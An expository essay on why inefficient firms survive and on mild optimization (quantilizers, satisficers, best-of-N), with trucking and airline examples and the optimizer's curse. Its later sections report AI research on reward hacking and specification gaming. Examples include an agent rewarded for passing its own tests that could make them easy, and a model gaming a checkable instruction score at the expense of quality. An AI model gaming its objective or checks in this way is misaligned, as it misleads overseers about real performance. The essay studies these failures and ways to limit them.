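This is a good objection to Friedman, but it doesn't apply to a firm that wastes fuel. The surviving firms in the model give up profit by holding more capital than their owners would like, and that extra capital protects them. Higher costs make a firm less safe because its capital grows more slowly. The result also concerns the very long run, and a profit maximizer could stay in business for longer than its managers' careers before it failed.

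### Small errors near the best decision

In 1985, George Akerlof and Janet Yellen gave a simpler reason to expect imperfect firms to survive. A firm loses very little when its decisions are only slightly worse than the best ones, so competition puts little pressure on it to improve.

Suppose the trucking firm's costs depend on how many trucks it runs. With too few, it has to hire expensive outside carriers, and with too many, some trucks stand idle. Costs are lowest at 400 trucks. With n trucks, the yearly cost in millions of dollars is

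96 + 0.0006 × (n − 400)²

| Trucks | Error in number of trucks | Extra cost | Increase in total cost | Fall in operating profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 404 | 1% | $9,600 | 0.01% | 0.24% |
| 420 | 5% | $240,000 | 0.25% | 6% |
| 440 | 10% | $960,000 | 1% | 24% |

Near the bottom of the cost curve, adding or removing one truck barely changes the cost. The loss grows with the square of the error, so an error ten times as large costs a hundred times as much. Economists call this a second-order loss.

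An optimality gap is already measured in cost, so a 1% gap means costs are 1% above the optimum, not 0.01%. In this example, that corresponds to running 40 trucks too many. The formula squares the error when it converts trucks into dollars, so the gap should not be squared again.

The argument also fails when a rule stops the planner before it reaches the bottom of the curve. The cheapest roster in the first example gave drivers exactly ten hours off because the rules allowed no less. Costs were still falling at that limit, so even one more minute of rest would raise them. If every extra hour raises costs by 0.5%, the first hour adds as much as the second. Strong optimization tends to produce plans like this, so a firm that restores some of the drivers' rest can't assume the loss will be second-order.

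### Large differences in productivity

Producers in the same industry have very different costs, which suggests that competition does not quickly remove firms with slightly higher costs. *What Determines Productivity?* (Syverson, 2010) surveys research on total factor productivity, which is output relative to all the labour, capital and materials a producer uses. Syverson had found earlier that within a narrowly defined American manufacturing industry, the plant at the 90th percentile typically makes 1.92 times as much as the plant at the 10th percentile from the same measured inputs. If both paid the same prices for inputs, the weaker plant's cost per unit would be almost twice as high. In China and India, the average ratio is more than five to one.

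Differences in output per worker can look even larger. Syverson (2004) found that in 1977, plants at the 75th percentile produced nearly twice as much per worker as plants at the 25th. But a plant can raise its output per worker by buying more machines, so total factor productivity is the better measure of efficiency.

The differences also last. When researchers predict a plant's productivity from its productivity a year earlier, they get a coefficient of about 0.6 to 0.8. A plant 10% below its industry's average would therefore be about 6–8% below it a year later and 2–5% below after three years.

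Part of the measured difference comes from things other than inefficiency, because total factor productivity is a residual and includes everything left out of the data, such as better materials or more skilled workers. Even so, measurement problems would have to be very large if true costs differed by only 1%.

Syverson reports that more productive businesses are more likely to survive in virtually every country, period and industry that researchers have studied. But the risk of closing is evidently low enough for many less productive plants to stay open for years.

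Most of these studies measure output by revenue, which hides part of the variation in efficiency. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008) studied industries where they could observe prices and physical quantities separately. Syverson explains in his survey that efficient producers tend to charge less, so physical productivity varies even more than productivity measured by revenue. Survival depends on profitability, which combines cost and price. A bakery that spends $1.00 on a loaf and sells it for $1.40 can outlast one that spends $0.90 and sells it for $1.00.

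According to Syverson's *Product Substitutability and Productivity Dispersion*, high-cost producers find it harder to survive when buyers can easily change suppliers. A shipper can switch between truckload carriers more easily than a factory can replace a supplier of specialised parts. Figures for the average manufacturing industry therefore probably understate the risk of being inefficient in trucking.

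### Texas power companies that bid badly

The Texas electricity market provides more direct evidence, because researchers could calculate what each company should have done. *Does Strategic Ability Affect Efficiency?* (Hortaçsu, Luco and colleagues, 2019) studies a spot auction in which generating companies offered to raise or lower their output from the amount they scheduled the day before. The auction opened in August 2001, and the study covers 99 hourly auctions between August 2002 and January 2003, after the companies had a year of practice.

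The researchers knew each company's marginal costs and its rivals' bids, so they could work out its most profitable bids and compare them with the ones it submitted. Only Reliant, one of the two largest companies, earned more than half of the extra profit available from taking part in the auction. Smaller companies often offered too little electricity at too high a price. In one auction, a company with nearly 400 MW of spare capacity offered only 35 MW, at a high price. As a result, more expensive plants ran in place of cheaper ones.

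If the sampled auctions were typical of the whole year, each company would have earned between $4.3 million and $37.4 million more by bidding as well as possible than by staying out of the auction. Following a simple rule based on public information about recent bids would have increased their profits. But the companies offered about as much capacity in the second year as in the first, and by 2005 only one of them had been sold.

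*Understanding Strategic Bidding in Restructured Electricity Markets*, an earlier study of the same market by Hortaçsu and Puller, found that smaller companies did move closer to the best bids over time. These companies may just have been learning slowly.

We can't conclude that these companies would have survived equally large mistakes everywhere in their business. The auction handled only about 2–5% of the electricity traded in Texas, and most of the rest was sold under contracts. The most profitable bids were usually above cost, so some of the profit the companies missed would have come from using market power. These were mistakes in selling electricity, so they don't show that the companies ran their plants inefficiently.

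### Virgin Atlantic's captains

Airlines have a stronger reason to look for small fuel savings, yet Virgin Atlantic had been missing some easy ones. *The Impact of Management Practices on Employee Productivity* (Gosnell, List and Metcalfe, 2018) reports a study, conducted with the airline, of all 335 of its eligible captains over 42,012 flights. In the 13 months before the experiment, captains adjusted the fuel load correctly before takeoff on 42% of flights, used no more fuel in the air than the flight plan predicted on 31%, and switched off at least one engine while taxiing to the gate on about 34%.

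The experiment ran from February to September 2014. The airline told every captain that it would be measuring fuel use, and the researchers randomly divided the captains into four groups:

- One group received no further information.
- Another received a monthly report on its performance.
- Another received the report and personal targets.
- The last group also earned £10 for charity for each target it met.

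Simply knowing they were being measured seems to have had the largest effect on captains. Among those who received no reports, the share of flights that met the in-air standard rose by 13.2 percentage points, after allowing for existing trends. The other two measures rose by 3.3 and 3.8 points. Reports added 7.9 points to efficient taxiing but had little effect on the other two measures. Captains with targets did better on all three, and the charity payments made no further difference.

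Gosnell and colleagues estimate that the airline saved 7,769 metric tons of fuel over the eight months, worth $6.1 million. Only 1,355 tons of this came from the reports, targets and charity payments, whose effects the researchers tested by comparing randomly chosen groups. They estimated the remaining 83% by comparing the same captains before and after the announcement. Something else could have changed at the same time, but the improvement was sudden, which makes monitoring a likely explanation.

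The announcement alone saved an estimated 496 kilograms of fuel per flight, which would be about 0.8% of the fuel on a long flight that burned 60 metric tons. Virgin Atlantic had therefore been competing while carrying a small inefficiency that it could reduce with a letter and better data. Its fuel efficiency manager said that the airline had only recently obtained detailed enough data, and that running the study took a lot of work.

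Other airlines have similar gaps. Gosnell and colleagues cite an estimate that a major American airline uses more than 1% of the fuel burned on an average flight to carry contingency fuel beyond a reasonable buffer. Pilots may value this extra fuel more than the researchers who called it unreasonable, so the airline may have chosen to keep some of the slack.

### Trucking failures and the end of Spirit Airlines

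Firms in these industries usually fail for several reasons at once. In 2024, the average truckload carrier had a margin of -2.3%, so a carrier one percentage point better than average would still have lost 1.3%. Two years earlier, the average margin was 8%, and a carrier one point worse than average would have made 7%. Conditions in the freight market mattered far more than a one-point difference in efficiency. The slump also closed Convoy, whose main strength was its algorithms.

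Many carriers shrank without closing. On average, they cut their truck numbers by 2.4% in 2025 and left another 10% of their trucks without drivers, according to ATRI. Fleets with more than 1,000 trucks still had healthy margins. These figures come from a survey of carriers still in business, so they don't show whether the ones that closed had higher costs.

Spirit Airlines, an American budget carrier, stopped flying on May 2, 2026. It then asked a bankruptcy court to let it wind down and sell its assets, according to AviationPros' *Spirit Airlines Seeks to Start Orderly Wind-Down to Sell Assets*. The immediate cause was fuel costs, which the war with Iran raised by nearly $100 million in March and April. Every airline faced higher fuel prices, but most kept flying.

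Spirit was already weak. By its first bankruptcy filing in November 2024, it had lost more than $2.5 billion since the start of 2020, according to CBS News' *Spirit Airlines shutting down after failed effort at government rescue deal*. It filed again in August 2025 and hoped to leave bankruptcy by the summer of 2026 after shedding billions of dollars in debt and lease obligations. The airline blamed oil prices for its closure, but Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said it had been in "dire straits long before the war".

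Spirit also had a revenue problem. Other low-cost airlines and the major carriers were competing fiercely for the same budget passengers, and Spirit cut 200 underperforming routes in 2025. Its low-cost strategy didn't protect it, because survival also depends on what passengers will pay.

A slightly better planner couldn't have eliminated Spirit's losses, which averaged about $500 million a year before its first bankruptcy. A 1% cost saving would have covered them only if Spirit's costs had been $50 billion a year, about a twentieth of what all the world's airlines spend. Larger operational changes might have helped. *How Spirit's 1st Bankruptcy Sowed The Seeds Of Its Collapse*, written by attorneys at the law firm Cleary for Law360, argues that the first bankruptcy left the airline's operations largely unchanged, and that this may have led to the second.

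Spirit also failed to secure a merger or a government rescue. The Justice Department had successfully sued to block its merger with JetBlue, and talks with Frontier, another low-cost airline, failed. The Trump administration then proposed a $500 million rescue in exchange for a 90% stake, but some of Spirit's bondholders opposed it. Even with losses this large, Spirit kept flying for more than six years after the start of 2020.

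### How long a firm can last

How long a firm survives with higher costs than its rivals depends on what the rivals earn, how much the firm owes and how much cash it has. Suppose the trucking firm, with revenue of $100 million, has $5 million in cash and pays $1 million a year in interest. Its rivals have the same debt and cash. It has stopped paying dividends, and it spends as much on replacing trucks as it records in depreciation. The table shows how long its cash lasts if its operating margin is one percentage point below its rivals'.

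| Rivals' operating margin | How long rivals last | How long the firm lasts | With another $5 million of credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | No limit | No limit | No limit |
| 2% | No limit | No limit (breaks even) | No limit |
| 1% | No limit (break even) | 5 years | 10 years |
| 0% | 5 years | 2.5 years | 5 years |
| −2.3% | 18 months | 14 months | 28 months |

Slightly lower efficiency matters most when rivals are just breaking even, because then only the less efficient firm runs out of money. In a slump like 2024, it makes that firm run out only about four months sooner. Debt can do as much harm as inefficiency. A firm with average costs but $2 million of interest would last exactly as long as the less efficient firm in the table.

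The credit column leaves out interest on the new loan, so it is somewhat optimistic. But a firm can gain time by keeping its old trucks longer, although its repair bills will rise.

Real margins vary, so a firm that makes money on average can still fail during a run of bad years. We can estimate that risk with a simplified version of Dutta and Radner's model. Suppose the trucking firm earns $4 million a year on average and keeps $1 million of it after interest, tax and $1.25 million in dividends. The amount it keeps has a yearly standard deviation of $3 million. If its operating margin were one point lower, it would keep $0.25 million on average, even after paying less tax.

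| | Fails within ten years | Fails eventually |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million in cash, normal costs | 29% | 33% |
| $5 million in cash, one point worse | 51% | 76% |
| $10 million in cash, normal costs | 7% | 11% |
| $10 million in cash, one point worse | 22% | 57% |

A one-point disadvantage greatly increases the risk of failure. But over ten years, the less efficient firm with $10 million in cash is safer than the more efficient firm with $5 million. Its lower average profit makes it the more likely of the two to fail only over a longer period. These estimates treat each year's result as independent of the last. In trucking, bad years tend to follow one another, so the true risks are probably higher.

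The firm could also offset its disadvantage by stopping dividends. It would then keep an average of $1.5 million a year, and with $5 million in cash, its risk of failing within ten years would fall from 51% to 18%, compared with 29% for the efficient firm that keeps paying dividends. But owners who receive nothing might replace the managers or sell the company long before it ran out of cash.

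## What weak optimization gives up, in percent

A trucking firm whose operating margin is one percentage point below its rivals' can often survive for years. Weak optimization might cost the firm much less than a point, or several points, depending on the method and how strictly the firm applies it. The cost is easiest to calculate for a quantilizer, because a single number, q, determines both how much the firm gives up and how much protection it gets.

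### How a quantilizer limits harm

Carey (2019) sets out the exact procedure in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* A quantilizer ranks the plans that the trusted dispatchers might write from cheapest to most expensive, each with the probability that they would write it. Starting with the cheapest, it selects plans until their probabilities add up to q. If the last plan takes the total past q, only the part of its probability that fits is counted. The quantilizer then divides each selected plan's probability by q, so that together they add up to one, and uses these new probabilities to draw one plan at random.

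When q is 0.1, the firm draws from the cheapest tenth of the plans its dispatchers would write. When q is 1, it imitates the dispatchers. As q approaches zero, it comes closer to always picking the cheapest plan they might write.

Dividing by q can make a plan at most 1/q times as likely as it was under the dispatchers. In the earlier example of three answers, drawing from the top half doubled the flawed answer's probability from 2% to 4%, the largest increase possible when q is 1/2.

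This leads directly to a limit on harm. Let D(a) be the probability that the dispatchers write plan a, Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer picks it, and h(a) the harm it does that the written objective leaves out. For every plan,

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

Multiplying both sides by h(a) and adding up over all plans gives

Σ Q(a)h(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)h(a)

The left side is the quantilizer's expected harm, and the sum on the right is the dispatchers' expected harm. With q at 0.1, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 10 times the dispatchers', and with q at 0.01 it is at most 100 times. According to MIRI, Jessica Taylor, who proposed the method, also proved that no other approach with the same limit on harm does better on the written objective. If no plan may become more than 1/q times as likely, raising the probability of the cheapest plans to that limit and dropping the rest gives the lowest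 expected cost.

The limit is useful only if the dispatchers' own rosters rarely cause harm. If 2% of their rosters exhaust the drivers, at most 20% of the quantilizer's rosters will do so when q is 0.1, but all of them could when q is 0.01.

The proof also requires that h(a) is never negative, meaning that a plan's hidden effects are never good. Suppose half of the dispatchers' rosters have a hidden benefit worth $50 and the other half do $50 of hidden harm. The average hidden effect is zero, but if the harmful rosters are the cheaper ones, a quantilizer with q at 0.5 will pick only harmful rosters. Carey shows that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only exact imitation of the dispatchers has any guarantee.

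MIRI also notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose drivers can cope with one exhausting day but not with five in a row. If the dispatchers write an exhausting roster on 2% of days, independently each day, five in a row will happen in about one week in 300 million. A quantilizer that draws a new roster every day with q at 0.1 could pick an exhausting one on 20% of days. Each day's risk would rise only tenfold, but five in a row would happen in one week in 3,125, which is 100,000 times as often.

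The firm could restore the tenfold limit by drawing whole weeks of rosters at once, but it would save less, because a week that is cheap on all five days is much rarer than a single cheap day. If daily costs vary independently, drawing from the cheapest tenth of weeks saves less than half as much as drawing from the cheapest tenth of days.

### What each setting costs

Suppose the dispatchers' plans cost $100 on average, with a standard deviation of $2 and a roughly normal distribution, and the best possible plan costs $92. The dispatchers would write a plan that cheap about once in 32,000 attempts. The average cost of the cheapest fraction q is

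100 − 2 × φ(z)/q

where z is the number of standard deviations below the mean at which the cheapest fraction ends, and φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve there. For the cheapest tenth, φ(z)/q is 1.755, so the average cost is about $96.50.

| q | Average cost | Gap above the best plan | Saving on the average trusted plan | Limit on expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100.00 | 8.7% | 0% | 1 times |
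| 0.5 | $98.40 | 7.0% | 1.6% | 2 times |
| 0.1 | $96.49 | 4.9% | 3.5% | 10 times |
| 0.01 | $94.67 | 2.9% | 5.3% | 100 times |
| 0.001 | $93.27 | 1.4% | 6.7% | 1,000 times |

Lowering q from 0.1 to 0.01 cuts the gap by two percentage points but makes the guarantee ten times weaker. Lowering it tenfold again, to 0.001, cuts the gap by only another point and a half. To get the gap down to 1%, the firm would have to set q at about 0.0005 and accept a limit on harm of 2,000 times the dispatchers' level.

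Firms can get most of this benefit without listing every possible plan. They can collect N plans from their dispatchers and use the cheapest, a method called best-of-N. The chosen plan can't do more harm than all N plans put together, so its expected harm is at most N times the dispatchers' average. The cheapest of 10 plans would cost $96.92 on average, the cheapest of 100 would cost $94.98, and the cheapest of 1,000 would cost $93.52. The gaps are 5.4%, 3.2% and 1.6%, slightly larger than a quantilizer's for the same limit on harm.

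All these gaps depend on how much the trusted plans vary and how far they are from the best one.

| Standard deviation | Best plan | Gap at q = 0.1 | Gap at q = 0.01 | Gap at q = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $92 | 4.9% | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| $1.00 | $92 | 6.8% | 5.8% | 5.0% |
| $1.00 | $96 | 2.3% | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| $0.50 | $98 | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |

Weak optimization is expensive when the dispatchers are consistent but the computer can find far better plans. Lowering q barely helps in that case, because the dispatchers would almost never write those plans themselves. If the dispatchers' plans are already close to the best one, even a strict setting adds only about 1% to modelled costs.

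In every row, the quantilizer does better than the average dispatcher. Suppose the trucking firm's routing costs are $40 million under the average trusted plan and would be 8% lower under the best one. With q at 0.1, the firm saves 3.5%, or $1.4 million, which raises its $4 million operating profit by 35% if prices stay the same. A rival that finds the best plan saves $3.2 million, so the firm is at a disadvantage only if some rival searches harder than it does.

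### Choosing q

A firm that knew the average hidden harm of its dispatchers' plans, k, could add the worst-case harm, k/q, to the average cost and choose the q with the lowest total. The table shows the results for three values of k, using the original example with a $2 standard deviation.

| q | k = $0.01 | k = $0.10 | k = $1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100.01 | $100.10 | $101.00 |
| 0.5 | $98.42 | $98.60 | $100.40 |
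| 0.1 | $96.59 | $97.49 | $106.49 |
| 0.01 | $95.67 | $104.67 | $194.67 |
| 0.001 | $103.27 | $193.27 | $1,093.27 |

With a hidden harm of one cent per $100 plan, the best of these settings is q = 0.01. The best setting rises to 0.1 at ten cents and 0.5 at a dollar. These are worst cases, in which all the harm is in the cheapest plans, so a firm that thought this unlikely would choose a lower q.

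According to ATRI's figures, a large trucking fleet pays about 9 cents a mile in deductibles, self-insured losses and litigation. That is nearly 4% of the average cost of running a truck. If the planner's objective left out these costs, k would be nearly $4, and the firm, planning for the worst case, should do little more than imitate its dispatchers. The firm would do much better to include estimated accident costs in the objective and use the quantilizer only to guard against harms it can't list.

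A maximizer can be the better choice if the hidden harm has a known limit. For example, if no plan can do more than $3 of hidden harm, the best plan costs at most $95 in total, less than any worst case in the table. Carey also proves that if hidden harm is limited but hidden benefits aren't, either full optimization or pure imitation has the best guarantee, and a quantilizer has a worse one.

In practice, nobody knows k for harms that nobody has thought of. *MONA* (2025), which proposes a different way to limit optimization, says quantilization's main shortcoming is the difficulty of judging what is "good enough". *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) leaves open when a quantilizing agent could set its own threshold from experience.

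Demski and Garrabrant worry that people will keep lowering a setting like q because each reduction seems to improve performance. Each reduction also increases the risk, until the system fails, possibly without warning. In the trucking example, a manager who lowered q from 0.1 to 0.01 would see costs fall by almost 2% and might see no harm for years.

In trucking, the obvious source for a trusted base distribution is dispatchers' past rosters, but many dispatchers already use planning software. If that software searches for the cheapest roster, the distribution already includes its output and any harm it causes.

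### Cost thresholds

How much a satisficer gives up depends on how it looks for a plan that meets its cost limit. Suppose the firm sets the limit at $97.44, which a tenth of the dispatchers' trusted plans would meet. If it draws from the trusted plans at random until one passes, it will look at about 10 plans and pay $96.49 on average. This method is equivalent to a quantilizer with q at 0.1 and has the same tenfold limit on harm.

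Instead, the firm could start with one plan and have software improve it step by step, stopping as soon as the plan costs less than $97.44, so the firm would pay just under that amount. It could also have the software search for the cheapest plan and then check its cost against the limit.

| Cost limit | Gap if it draws trusted plans | Gap if it improves a plan until it passes | Gap if it searches for the cheapest |
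|---|---|---|---|
| $97.44 | 4.9% | 5.9% | 0% |
| $95.35 | 2.9% | 3.6% | 0% |
| $93.82 | 1.4% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Limit on expected harm | 10, 100 or 1,000 times | None | None |

Improving a plan until it passes is the worst option in the table, because the firm pays more than with a quantilizer and the software may still have reached $97.44 through changes no dispatcher would make, such as cutting every rest break to the legal minimum. Searching for the cheapest plan adds no cost but also gives no protection, because a $92 plan meets every limit.

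Someone also has to update a fixed threshold when prices change. If diesel became much more expensive, there might be no plan that cost less than $97.44, and if it became much cheaper, nearly every plan would. A quantilizer avoids this problem because it uses only the ranking of the plans.

Giving the system a goal that it can fully achieve doesn't solve the problem either. GreaterWrong's entry on mild optimization describes an AI whose only goal is to paint at least one car pink. It gains nothing by painting more, but it can never be completely certain that it has painted one. If it maximizes its chance of success, it will prefer a plan with a 99.99% chance to one with a 99.9% chance, however extreme the first plan is. Similarly, a planner told only to deliver a parcel on time might send a second van, then a third, in case the others broke down.

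MIRI argues that a quantilizer, unlike a satisficer, can avoid handing its job to a maximizer, because it rarely does anything that is rare in its base distribution. This works only if the people it imitates don't routinely do so themselves.

### Google DeepMind's objection

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind discuss satisficers and quantilizers as possible safeguards for AI systems that match or exceed the most skilled people at a wide range of non-physical tasks. They expect these methods to perform significantly worse because limiting optimization "uniformly restricts the agent's planning and execution capabilities", and they don't expect the added safety to justify the lost performance.

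The example supports the objection when the best plan is far outside the trusted range. A gap of 4.9% is larger than many profit margins in trucking and airlines, although it applies only to the costs the planner controls. The objection is much weaker when the gap is about 1%, or a fraction of a percent, as with New England's near-best power schedules.

A firm could respond by limiting the planner only on risky decisions. If a quantilizer with a 4.9% gap handles rosters that make up a fifth of the controlled costs, and the firm fully optimizes everything else, the gap across all controlled costs is about 1%. Taylor proposed a related approach that requires the system to keep its impact low only within a specified domain, which MIRI calls "targeted-impact" quantilization.

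But the firm has to know which decisions are risky, and unexpected harms may come from the ones it thought were safe. The decisions also affect one another. If a fully optimized routing program moves most deliveries to the middle of the night, every roster the quantilizer can choose from will be tiring.

The firm could also improve the trusted plans. If training and better information reduce the dispatchers' average cost from $100 to $98, with the same spread, the gap at a q of 0.1 falls from 4.9% to 2.7%. This reduction is slightly more than the firm would gain by lowering q to 0.01, and the limit stays at 10 times the dispatchers' harm. However, the dispatchers' new plans must be no more harmful than the old ones. Live tracking of trucks probably meets that condition better than pressure on dispatchers to cut costs.

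Shah and colleagues also discuss limiting how far ahead an AI system plans, which they think may reduce performance less. *MONA* trains a system to consider only the near-term results of each step, while an overseer rewards steps that look sensible. Suppose an AI agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. If it is rewarded for passing its own tests, it has a reason to make them easy. With *MONA*, the agent's reward for writing the tests doesn't depend on whether the program later passes them, so it gains nothing by making them easy.

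### Measured losses and gains

The objection is a prediction rather than a measured result. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that most methods of this kind, apart from *MONA*'s, had not been tried in the most advanced AI systems, and that more experiments are needed to find out whether they can compete.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simple tasks in which the written reward differed from the true goal. In one, people steered a simulated one-legged robot by hand in 3,835 recorded attempts. The true goal was to hop forward without falling, but the written reward was for leaning forward. A system trained to maximize the reward leaned forward and fell over. The other tasks were driving a car out of a valley and playing video pinball without trapping the ball in a corner to collect points.

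The quantilizers achieved the true goal better than the maximizer in all three tasks. On the hopping task, a quantilizer trained on the best 1% of attempts also clearly did better than plain imitation of the human players, but on the other two tasks quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. This may be partly because there was too little data, since only 380 pinball games were recorded and the best 1% of those is about four. A firm with a few hundred past rosters would have the same difficulty at low values of q.

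More recent experiments test softer versions of best-of-N, which choose among candidates at random, favoring those with higher scores, instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, tried this on a simulated robot that has to move objects without hitting obstacles or people's hands. At each decision, an AI model proposed 75 possible movements. A separate simulator, the verifier, predicted the result of each movement and scored it for safety and progress.

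The researchers deliberately introduced one of three errors into the verifier. It either treated the robot's arm as less responsive than it was, treated it as more responsive, or misjudged where objects were. They ran each of the 60 tasks ten times per setting. In the table, the number before the slash is the percentage of attempts in which the robot finished the task safely, and the number after it is the percentage in which it broke a safety rule.

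| Error in the verifier | No selection | Highest score of 75 | Best soft setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm less responsive | 43.8 / 10.3 | 48.7 / 7.8 | 53.0 / 5.2 |
| Arm more responsive | 43.8 / 10.3 | 47.8 / 9.5 | 52.2 / 7.2 |
| Wrong object positions | 43.8 / 10.3 | 44.5 / 9.8 | 45.8 / 8.2 |

In this experiment, weaker optimization seems to have improved performance. However, the gains of 4.3 and 4.4 points in safe completion are only about one and a half times their standard error, and the table shows the best of four soft settings for each type of error. The best setting also differed between the types of error, so someone who didn't know what was wrong with the verifier couldn't have picked it in advance. The softest setting lost most of the benefit of having a verifier.

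With an accurate verifier, always choosing the highest-scoring movement completed the task safely in 49.8% of attempts, a lower rate than the best soft settings achieved with the two arm errors. The difference may be chance, but even the accurate verifier predicted only five control steps ahead. A movement can score well over five steps and still leave the robot badly placed for the rest of the task, so the score was an imperfect objective even when the predictions were right. Transport planners have a similar problem when they optimize one day at a time.

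Most of the harm from searching through more candidates came from a few tasks. When the verifier misjudged object positions, the robot successfully handed over a soda in 50% of attempts with 5 candidates, but in only 10% with 75. Khattar and colleagues picked that task because it showed the effect strongly. Across all tasks and errors, taking the best of 75 candidates was still slightly better than no selection, so a firm that looked only at averages would have missed the failures.

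A safety filter didn't prevent these mistakes. The researchers also tried discarding every movement that the verifier predicted to be unsafe, then taking the remaining one that made the most progress. As the number of candidates rose from 5 to 75, the number of unsafe choices rose from 95 to 161, because the system found more unsafe movements that the verifier wrongly predicted to be safe.

Similarly, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that for a broad class of selection methods, including best-of-N, true quality rises and then falls as selection becomes stronger. It proposes an algorithm, HedgeTune, to find the setting where quality peaks.

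Soft selection has a drawback even if it avoids the fall in quality. With best-of-N, the chosen answer scores at least as well as an ordinary one N times out of N + 1, so with 99 candidates it does so 99% of the time. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) proves that for one kind of soft selection, this percentage levels off below 100% as candidates are added. In return, the average amount by which the score overstates an answer's quality also stays below a fixed limit.

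A quantilizer protects against rare harms better than soft selection does. In the example with trusted plans, the firm could tune a soft rule to have the same average cost as the quantilizer, $96.49. With an unlimited supply of candidates, the soft rule would make the $92 plan about 240 times as likely as it was under the dispatchers, while the quantilizer would make it only 10 times as likely.

Another approach is to search hard but mark down unusual candidates. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts a penalty from the scores of answers unlike the model's typical ones. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) instead trains a model with a bonus for answers whose likelihood under the original model falls within a set range. The aim is for the model to follow instructions that a program can check without giving worse answers.

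When the researchers removed the lower limit of that range, so that very unlikely answers could also earn the bonus, the instruction-following score rose from 22.22 to 43.00. But the quality score fell from 3.98 to 2.16, and the answers became 78% shorter. With both limits in place, the model improved on both scores. Someone who looked only at the instruction-following score would have thought the lower limit was making the model worse.

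## How much of a modelled one percent appears in real costs

A quantilizer that drew from the cheapest tenth of the trusted plans had a gap of 4.9%, but that figure came from modelled costs. Planning software estimates travel times, waits at docks and fuel use. If those estimates are wrong, the realised gap, the part that shows up in the firm's accounts, may be much smaller than 4.9%.

### The optimizer's curse

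Suppose a program compares ten rosters that would each really cost $100. Its cost estimates are right on average, but each has an independent random error with a standard deviation of $1. The program picks the roster with the lowest estimate. That estimate averages $98.46, so the firm expects to save about 1.5%, but it saves nothing because all the rosters cost the same.

James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. The plan with the lowest estimate usually ranks first partly because the program underestimated its cost, so the chosen plan tends to disappoint. Their examples, which Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, go up to ten options. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* puts the expected disappointment with 30 options at about two standard deviations. The same calculation gives the last two rows of this table.

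| Rosters compared | Average lowest estimate | True cost | Disappointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $99.44 | $100 | $0.56 |
| 3 | $99.15 | $100 | $0.85 |
| 10 | $98.46 | $100 | $1.54 |
| 30 | $97.96 | $100 | $2.04 |
| 100 | $97.49 | $100 | $2.51 |
| 1,000 | $96.76 | $100 | $3.24 |

A faster computer that compares 1,000 rosters instead of ten would double the promised saving without lowering the real cost by a cent.

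The proof is short. Let i be the plan the program chooses and j the plan that is truly cheapest, and write C for true cost and V for estimated cost. Then C(i) is at least C(j), because j is truly cheapest, and V(i) is at most V(j), because the program chose i. Therefore

C(i) − V(i) ≥ C(j) − V(j)

The right side averages zero because the estimate for any given plan is right on average. The left side, the firm's disappointment, must therefore average zero or more.

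The disappointment is greatest when the rosters have equal true costs. If their true costs differ, the program is more likely to pick the cheapest one, and the disappointment shrinks. In *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (2007), Smith and Winkler published new figures for this case after a reader found an error in their simulation. The table applies those figures to three rosters with evenly spaced true costs, again with errors of $1.

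| Difference between neighbouring rosters | Chance of picking the cheapest | Average disappointment |
|---|---|---|
| $0.20 | 42% | $0.84 |
| $1.00 | 73% | $0.54 |
| $2.00 | 92% | $0.21 |
| $3.00 | 98% | $0.07 |

The original paper put the disappointment at only 22 cents for rosters $1 apart, less than half the correct figure. Even when one roster really is 1% cheaper than the next, a program with 1% errors picks the wrong one more than a quarter of the time.

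Whether a modelled lead of 1% is meaningful depends on how accurately the program estimates the difference between two plans. If two rosters have the same true cost and independent errors of 1%, their estimated costs will differ by at least 1% about 48% of the time. With errors of 0.2%, that would happen about once in 2,500 comparisons.

Errors that affect every plan equally don't change the ranking. If the program uses the wrong diesel price, its cost estimates may all be off by 5% and still rank the routes correctly. When the errors in two plans have a correlation of 0.9, a false lead of 1% or more appears in only about one in 40 comparisons, even though each estimate is typically off by 1%. Plans for the same trucks on the same roads share many errors, so planning software is often better at comparing plans than at predicting the final bill.

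### How much of a modelled difference is real

Real plans do differ in cost. Suppose their true costs have a standard deviation of s around the average and the errors have a standard deviation of e, with both following normal distributions. The share of a modelled difference that we should expect to be real is then

s² / (s² + e²)

The table shows what happens when a program picks the best of ten plans that cost $100 on average, with errors of $1.

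| Spread of true costs (s) | Modelled saving | Expected real saving | Share that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $3.44 | $2.75 | 80% |
| $1.00 | $2.18 | $1.09 | 50% |
| $0.50 | $1.72 | $0.34 | 20% |
| $0.20 | $1.57 | $0.06 | 4% |

As a firm's plans improve, the remaining options get closer together in true cost, but its traffic forecasts don't get more accurate. For firms that already plan well, most of the last 1% saving the program calculates may therefore be error.

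Smith and Winkler recommend this kind of Bayesian correction, which pulls each estimate toward what the firm expected before seeing it. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician's blog post, describes a paper published the year after Smith and Winkler's that also used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, a method that can estimate the spread of true costs from the data. Ben-Haim asks where the firm would get the probabilities this correction needs. A carrier could estimate them from years of modelled and actual costs, but a firm that has just bought its first planner would not have those records.

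If every estimate is equally reliable, the correction leaves the ranking unchanged, so the firm should still choose the plan with the lowest estimated cost. Random error makes strong optimization save less than the model predicts, but it doesn't make it harmful, as an omission from the objective can. The correction matters when the firm decides whether the saving is worth paying for or taking risks for. If only half of a modelled difference is real, a quantilizer that gives up 2% in the model gives up about 1% in real costs.

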